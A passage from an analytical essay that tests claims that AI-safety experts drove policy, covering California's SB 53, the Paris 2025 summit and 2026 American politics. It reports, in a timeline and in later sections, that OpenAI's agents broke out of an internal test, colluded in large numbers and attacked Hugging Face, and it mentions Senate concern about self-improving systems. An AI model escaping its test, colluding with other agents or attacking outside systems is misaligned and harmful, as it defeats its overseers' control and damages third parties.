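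Advocates of safety rules got the part of their programme that leading companies could most easily accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already publishing safety plans, so a duty to publish one added little to what they already did. An earlier draft of SB 53 included outside audits, which had strong support among the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues, but the audits were dropped before the final vote.

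### When experts and companies want the same text

The passage of SB 53 is poor evidence that experts influenced California, because Anthropic wanted the law too. Suppose that, with Anthropic's support, the bill had an 80% chance of passing if the experts mattered and the same chance if they did not. An investigator who began with a 30% belief in the experts' influence should still hold a 30% belief after the bill passes:

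(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 30%

The defeat of SB 1047 is more informative. Prominent experts campaigned for the bill, and most of the large developers campaigned against it. Its defeat has more than one possible explanation, since other experts also opposed it and the governor may have had his own objections to its design. But if a circle of experts drove policy, it should have won more often when companies resisted.

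Investigators can learn more from single clauses than from whole laws. New York kept its 72-hour deadline even as the rest of its text moved closer to California's law, which usually gives developers 15 days. If the negotiating record showed that companies had asked for 15 days and that an outside group's evidence had persuaded Hochul to refuse, that would be nearly conclusive evidence of the group's influence. But the deadline was already in the bill legislators passed, so its sponsors may simply have defended their own idea.

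The experts could also have influenced the companies before either side went to the legislature. METR and other nonprofits had urged developers to write safety plans before any state required them. If a company adopted a practice on outside advice and a state later made it law, the bill's drafting history would not show the experts' influence. Tracing it would require the companies' internal records, which outsiders rarely see.

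Each additional state adds less evidence of expert influence than it seems to. Illinois legislators took up SB 315 in 2026, when the California and New York texts were already public. Any wording the bill shares with those laws could have been copied from them, so it would not show that experts had separately persuaded Illinois.

### Kalish on the United States and China

Critics see Britain and the state laws as evidence of the experts' power. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis written in the government department at William & Mary, Kalish (2025) instead asks why the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. Using Haas's theory, he finds that the movement had many features of an epistemic community. In his view, it failed because competition between the two powers made governments put strategic advantage first.

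In the United States, the Biden administration was at first receptive to safety rules. Political division and pressure for deregulation then weakened that support, and the government returned to treating AI as a strategic asset to deploy. In China, the state supported ethical principles for AI and gave experts a place in its institutions, but it favoured ideological conformity and national security in its policy. Kalish concludes that governments can sideline even a strong community of experts when the experts' aims conflict with the governments' ideas of power.

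The thesis adds a condition that Belfield's favourable 2020 assessment lacked. A community with access, data and cohesion can still fail if its advice would slow a country down in a race its leaders want to win. But both countries in the comparison are rivals in that race, and the experts failed in both, so the two cases alone can't show that they would have succeeded without the rivalry. Britain is a useful third case because it is outside the contest. Experts helped to build a lasting institution there, which fits Kalish's argument, though Britain also differs from both powers in many other ways.

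Company lobbying is a rival explanation for the American result. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology leaders spread the idea of a race with China through newspaper advertisements and industry papers. One advertisement, addressed to President Trump, read "America Must Win the AI War". If officials adopted the idea from companies that wanted to avoid regulation, then one lobby defeated another partly by invoking great-power competition. Process tracing could test this by checking whether defence officials were using the same arguments before the companies' campaign began.

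General opposition to regulation may also explain part of the setback. The Trump administration's 2026 framework left out algorithmic bias, even though rules against biased hospital software would do little to slow a race for the most powerful models. A government motivated only by competition with China would have had less reason to omit such rules.

Kalish's verdict on China also depends on what counts as influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, to the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Leading Chinese figures attended the Bletchley summit and signed the extinction statement, which helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject, though still secondary to economic growth. After Britain and the United States created their institutes, an internationally connected group in China developed a body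 that could take part in global talks.

This is one of the better-supported cases of a small group helping to create an institution, and it happened outside the Anglo-American circle that most critics describe. It does not refute Kalish, because a body that represents China abroad may have little effect on what Chinese companies build. But some of these events happened after his study ends in 2024.

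Experts can also keep working together after governments stop. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) finds that policy cooperation between the two countries broke down under the second Trump administration while joint research on AI governance intensified. The researchers produced a shared glossary and risk assessments, but their work had less influence on policy.

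### Paris, February 2025

On 3 February 2025, a week before governments met again in Paris, 30 researchers, including Bengio and Belfield, recommended giving the AI summits a more formal structure. Their paper, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), credited the meetings at Bletchley and Seoul with the declaration, safety commitments from companies and Bengio's scientific report. It attributed these successes to the summits' format, regular schedule and ability to obtain concrete promises.

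France renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit and widened its subject to innovation and economic opportunity. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an account by the AI safety researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes how participants had to arrange presentations on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around the city. The organisers put discussion of Bengio's report in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that existential risk was science fiction. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion fund.

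The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and criticised countries that wanted burdensome rules. *The Times* reported that the United States had insisted that the final statement not mention existential risk, environmental damage or the United Nations. Neither the United States nor Britain signed it. Britain complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

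Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that he and many others in the safety community had expected governments to respect what the Bletchley summit had begun, and underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing. The admission is credible because it doesn't flatter him or his colleagues. Discussion of present harms was also muted, so AI ethics researchers did not gain the influence that the catastrophe experts lost.

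Paris counts heavily against the strong form of the small-circle claim, that the experts could set governments' agenda even against their wishes. The experts had better evidence than in 2023, a completed international report and a growing body of funders and institutes, yet they couldn't keep their subject a main focus of the summit. Suppose someone gave the strong form a 30% chance of being true, and thought a summit like Paris had a 10% chance of happening if it were true and a 50% chance if it were false. Paris should then lower their belief in it to about 8%. Paris does little to weaken the more modest claim that experts gain influence when a host government already wants their help, because that claim predicts both Bletchley and Paris.

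Some results of the Bletchley summit survived the change of mood. Britain's institute continued under a new government, which renamed it the AI Security Institute in the week the Paris summit ended, and it still supplies staff for Bengio's report. In light of this narrower focus, Ó hÉigeartaigh advised colleagues to pursue security risks through separate channels with technical and security experts, where he thought American officials would be easier to persuade, rather than try to steer the next summit back to Bletchley's aims.

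## The American dispute over AI risk in 2026

Nineteen months after the Paris summit, AI risk became a national political issue in the United States. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked another company, employees of the AI developers asked the government to slow their own industry, and a researcher resigned with a warning that drew more than 170 million views. Critics say an organised circle produced the reaction. Defenders of the experts say the alarm followed real incidents, which no advocate had caused.

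### From the attack to the accord

The Trump administration had already started to become more cautious. In May Trump postponed an order under which developers would have volunteered their models for government checks, saying that he "did not like" parts of it, according to a summary by the Institute for Family Studies. On 2 June he issued an executive order on AI security, and four days later a national security memorandum. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the two directives as a departure from the relative freedom that companies had until then.

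| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act |
| 28 July | Some 1,300 employees of frontier developers sign the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 26 August | METR and Redwood Research publish their investigation of the attack |
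| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei publishes his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 14–15 September | Trump calls the danger a hoax, and officials attack effective altruism |
| 29 September | Trump and the heads of six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 4 October | Trump names the head of a "Super Intelligence Force" |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
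| 3 December | The companies agree dates for carrying out the accord |

In the July letter, the employees asked the government to slow the automation of AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Four days later, Amodei published an essay urging the government and the developers to coordinate on limiting the pace. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company endorsed it within hours.

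Most of the people who signed or wrote these appeals were insiders by the employment test. The 1,300 signatories worked for frontier developers, Amodei runs one, and Coxon became an outsider only on the day he resigned. Independent experts investigated the attack, helped to organise the letter and spread Coxon's message. A critic who says that outside experts drove the events therefore has to show that those experts influenced the insiders as well as the politicians.

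The White House answered by attacking effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The whole thing is a hoax." The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A White House memo quoted by Khaleej Times accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", a jibe at its interest in animal welfare.

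Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, says officials behind the campaign feared losing ground to China and feared that a slowdown would sink a stock market that AI shares had lifted. She also thinks opponents of regulation wanted to discredit public worry before it turned into law. The effective altruism movement was a convenient target because, according to a 2024 survey on its own forum, about 70% of its members lean left and their average age is 32.

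Two weeks later Trump signed the accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor their systems through internal controls, set up teams to run those controls, create an independent committee to oversee the teams, and work with outside auditors. Trump called the accord morally binding, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

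### The accusation at full strength

By then, Sacks had been making his case for almost a year. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that in October 2025 Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. After Coxon's resignation, Sacks argued that organisations tied to effective altruism were pushing for rules that could handicap the United States against its competitors.

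Goertzel also described Coxon's background. In 2021, before he worked on large AI models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London residence for people who want to change politics through technology. Newspeak House had reportedly received money from two effective altruist funds. According to one watchdog's reading of tax filings, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship a year later from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. For years, the career charity 80,000 Hours had told young people worried about AI to take jobs at the leading developers and change them from within. Goertzel concluded that Coxon was a committed "doomer" who entered the industry, waited, and chose his moment with the help of his network.

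The Stanford Review joined the separate events into a single campaign. Its case is strongest on the overlap between people who were supposed to be independent of one another:

- The letter had organisational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for a philanthropic group that received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund.
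- Ajeya Cotra, who helped to write the METR and Redwood report, used to work at Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood. She is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation in which METR began and once shared a home with Amodei.
- *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes. Two of them belonged to Kokotajlo and to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel.

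On this account, the events built on one another. The attack prompted the letter, the investigation gave technical support to the fears expressed in it, and Coxon cited the attack when he resigned. By the time Amodei published his essay, Congress and the press were already paying attention, and 27 members of Congress had reposted Coxon's thread.

### Checking the details

Several of the supporting claims are inaccurate. The Stanford Review names two of Encode's funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, and states that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both. Tallinn provides most of the fund's money and was one of several founders of the institute, but Max Tegmark was the institute's president in 2025, and its fortune came largely from Vitalik Buterin. The money that the newspaper attributes to one donor therefore came from at least two. Encode's income is still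 connected to the field, because both funders care about catastrophic risk.

The newspaper also writes that more than 1,200 agents colluded to escape their test. METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The Stanford Review presents Ted Lieu's Kill Switch bill as a direct response to the attack, and Lieu did cite the attack when he introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But the bill may not cover such an attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it applies to systems offered to other users and to incidents outside structured testing, whereas the attack began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. This mismatch suggests that Lieu had much of the text ready before July, as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict, though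 hasty drafting could also explain it. The FRONTIER Act certainly began before July, since it grew out of a draft that its sponsors released in June.

Some of the ties are real but prove little. Hedley, Barnes and Redwood's founder have accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, which anyone can join. Goertzel himself calls the exact size of Coxon's scholarship "online gossip", because the records for individual recipients no longer seem to be public. The newspaper's list also has the boundary problem, since it starts from one movement.

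Cotra's ties raise a more serious question, which The Stanford Review does not ask directly. She was investigating OpenAI, and her husband once lived with the head of Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Readers of the investigation should know that. But OpenAI itself brought in METR and Redwood, and The Stanford Review does not identify any error in their 91 pages.

### How much of the publicity was planned

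Coxon says that he decided to leave the industry on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a *Wall Street Journal* profile reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that those people quickly amplified his message.

The 18 minutes are equally consistent with that account and with the accusation. A newspaper can't publish an interview before a resignation unless someone arranged it in advance, but people who resign in public often give one newspaper the story first. The reposts are better evidence of a shared plan. Kokotajlo would not normally notice an account without followers within 15 minutes. He and Calvin may have found it through the *Journal*'s interview, but more probably Coxon had told them to expect it.

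According to a later report, Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the technology publication Pirate Wires saw an email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. When a Fox News presenter asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, he answered, "Not at all." If Pirate Wires is right, that answer was at best misleading. It is also hard to reconcile with his own statement that he had sought advice. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately answered the publication's questions. The firm's clients have included both Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who studies present harms, so hiring it does not indicate which camp a client belongs to.

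Campaigners were organising publicity well before July. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley where people who usually made videos about romance novels or climate change got advice on warning the public about rogue AI. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer, spoke at the event.

Their opponents organise too. Tom's Hardware reported on Acutus, an obscure news site that used automated interviewers posing as journalists. An investigator linked the site to Leading the Future, the super PAC that wants light regulation. The link was the head of a public relations firm, who shared Acutus articles and whose clients include a company run by one of the super PAC's founders. This connection is about as indirect as those in The Stanford Review, so the same standard of proof should apply to both. The administration's attacks on effective altruism in mid-September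 also look coordinated, since several senior officials took up the same theme within days.

Wijesinghe and other members insist that the movement is not a single body. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, told the news agency AFP, in a report published by Khaleej Times, that having no leader is a good thing. Ten people in a movement without a leader could still plan an announcement together, so these denials count only against the claim that effective altruists as a whole acted on orders.

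The Stanford Review's charge of premeditation is much broader. Everything else depended on the attack, which nobody in the movement could have scheduled. Six days after Coxon's post, Maxime Fournes, head of the campaign group PauseAI, published an appeal titled "Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything" and called the moment "the kind of chance we have dreamed of", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. People carrying out a plan would not usually need to tell their allies to drop everything nearly a week after its main event, though Fournes may not have known about any such plan.

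The advocates disagreed about what to demand. Fournes wanted a treaty to pause frontier development, while the letter's signatories asked their own government to slow automated research. By December, a new group called Irreplaceable was spending a seven-figure sum to campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute was asking for compulsory audits. There is good evidence that several people worked together to promote Coxon's resignation, and the letter's organisers were open about their role, but this evidence does not show that there was a plan for the whole summer.

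### Real incidents and an existing fear

"Manufactured" alarm can mean that the people who raised it were insincere, or that the public would not have worried without a campaign.

The evidence that Coxon was insincere is weak. He reportedly left two months before he would have received his shares. He had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and Goertzel, his sharpest critic, concedes that his fears seem heartfelt. Goertzel takes this early interest as a sign that Coxon joined the industry to change it from inside. The *Journal*'s profile describes a less purposeful career. A friend warned Coxon that pretraining, the stage that gives models most of their abilities, might be dangerous and tried to persuade him to stop working on it, but he carried on. A former colleague called him a "normal researcher". Coxon said he had assumed that governments would slow development down if necessary.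 He could have worried about AI since his teens and still have changed his mind about the companies in 2026.

Some critics suspect that AI companies talk of doom because it helps the largest developers obtain rules that suit them. Mowshowitz replies that companies trying to spread fear would not discourage their own staff from talking about doom, which he says they do, especially at Anthropic. That is a fair point about employees, but Amodei could still both believe what he wrote and expect his company to gain from it.

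It is harder to establish whether the public would have worried anyway, but earlier resignations offer a rough comparison. In 2024 William Saunders told a Senate committee that he had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to make responsible decisions about advanced AI. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril". Neither warning spread as Coxon's did, although the nonprofits, donors and forums that critics blame for his fame already existed. This suggests that the network could not create alarm at will, since it had good opportunities to do so before September.

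Understanding AI points out that by then the companies had been reporting one failure after another to control their agents since the start of the summer, and Americans were already angry about data centres. Better publicity could also explain some of the difference, because nobody has shown that Saunders or Sharma had a communications firm.

The publicity increased attention to AI. The pollster David Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in the week after Coxon's post as in the previous year. Polls on the danger itself show widespread worry but don't show what caused it. In a September poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Forlini cites another poll in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and thinks worry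 grew after the White House began its attacks. If so, those attacks may have brought the experts some of their audience.

In an exit poll for the November election, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The poll doesn't show how many of them were thinking about Coxon's warning, because the question combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which people oppose for reasons such as electricity prices.

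Other groups had their own reasons to respond. Within days, the consumer organisation Public Citizen took up the warning in *Concerns over AI Corporations’ Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*. The newsletter Obsolete dismissed the talk of coordination as "conspiracy theories", which goes too far given the communications firm and the early reposts. The best reading of September is that a campaign quickly spread a fear it had not invented.

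### The White House's refusal

The administration has adopted no binding rule that the experts asked for. Its June directives came before the attack, the letter and the resignation, so those events cannot have prompted them. After the warnings in September, Trump rejected an international slowdown. The accord that followed left the companies to police themselves, as Trump put it.

The accord included outside audits, which independent experts had long recommended. But Amodei and other company heads had also called for more outside oversight, and they signed the text. As with California's SB 53, both experts and companies wanted the agreement, so it is hard to tell which of them influenced it. The experts also wanted audits that a company could not decline. Nat Purser, who directs American policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, argues that oversight gets harder as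 models become more powerful, because people have more trouble understanding why the models act as they do.

On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for the promises. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their boards' committees will only "aim" to meet by then. The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", a fair description of what went wrong in July. Any competent accident investigator might have asked for this, so the wording is better evidence of the attack's influence than of any particular adviser's.

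The new federal bodies reflect the administration's own concerns. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President Vance and Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). The list does not mention nonprofit researchers, though they might count as a public interest group. In November the Justice Department created its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence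 Task Force* (2026). It targets people who misuse AI rather than systems that escape control.

### Meetings and drafts in Congress

Congress was far more receptive. The lawmakers who crowded into Soares's meeting asked him "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?" In Haas's theory, such questions give specialists an opportunity to influence policy.

At the Senate hearing on rogue AI, three of the five witnesses came from nonprofits concerned with catastrophic risk: Painter of METR, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and Kokotajlo. The viewer whose notes Mowshowitz relays thought that senators of both parties wanted new laws and stricter liability for developers. One senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves. The viewer was delighted by the hearing, so he may have overstated the consensus. He also noticed that most of the senators already knew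 the details of the attack and could explain why self-improving systems might become uncontrollable. They had learned this before the witnesses spoke, perhaps from staff, the press or earlier briefings.

Little of this interest has become law. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. The House then began a seven-week recess. By early December, lawmakers had still not agreed on the main ideas for a bill or on whether federal rules should override state ones.

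The drafts had become much stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and one Republican | One Democrat | One Democrat |
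| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Compulsory safety standards | Approval before release | No binding federal standards |
| AI systems that build better AI | The regulator could limit growth in their abilities | No direct limit on pace | Disclosure and audits |

Changes to the FRONTIER Act are the best public evidence of how the summer's events affected legislation. The June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state rules for three years. The July bill would have barred states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline that keeps the stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version also adds audits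 for systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte has not endorsed her version.

Those audits deal with the main subject of the employees' letter, so the warnings probably had some effect on the text. It is harder to tell how much independent experts contributed, because the letter's signatories worked for the developers, although two nonprofits helped them. Trahan's party also won the election between the two versions, which gave her less reason to compromise with Obernolte over state laws. If drafts from August or September already contained the audits, the election could not explain them, and an email from METR or Encode with the same language would be strong evidence of the experts' influence.

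The SAFE AI Act comes closer to what advocates of a slowdown want. Its regulator could limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But the bill is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

Some outside experts are now adapting their advice to fit the White House's position. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their bills with the administration's March 2026 framework. The framework's priorities include child safety, electricity prices and intellectual property, none of which would restrain a system that escaped its developer's control.

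The Democrats' new majorities are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes. They hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so an ordinary AI bill would need the support of four Republican senators. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor. If Trump vetoed an AI bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.
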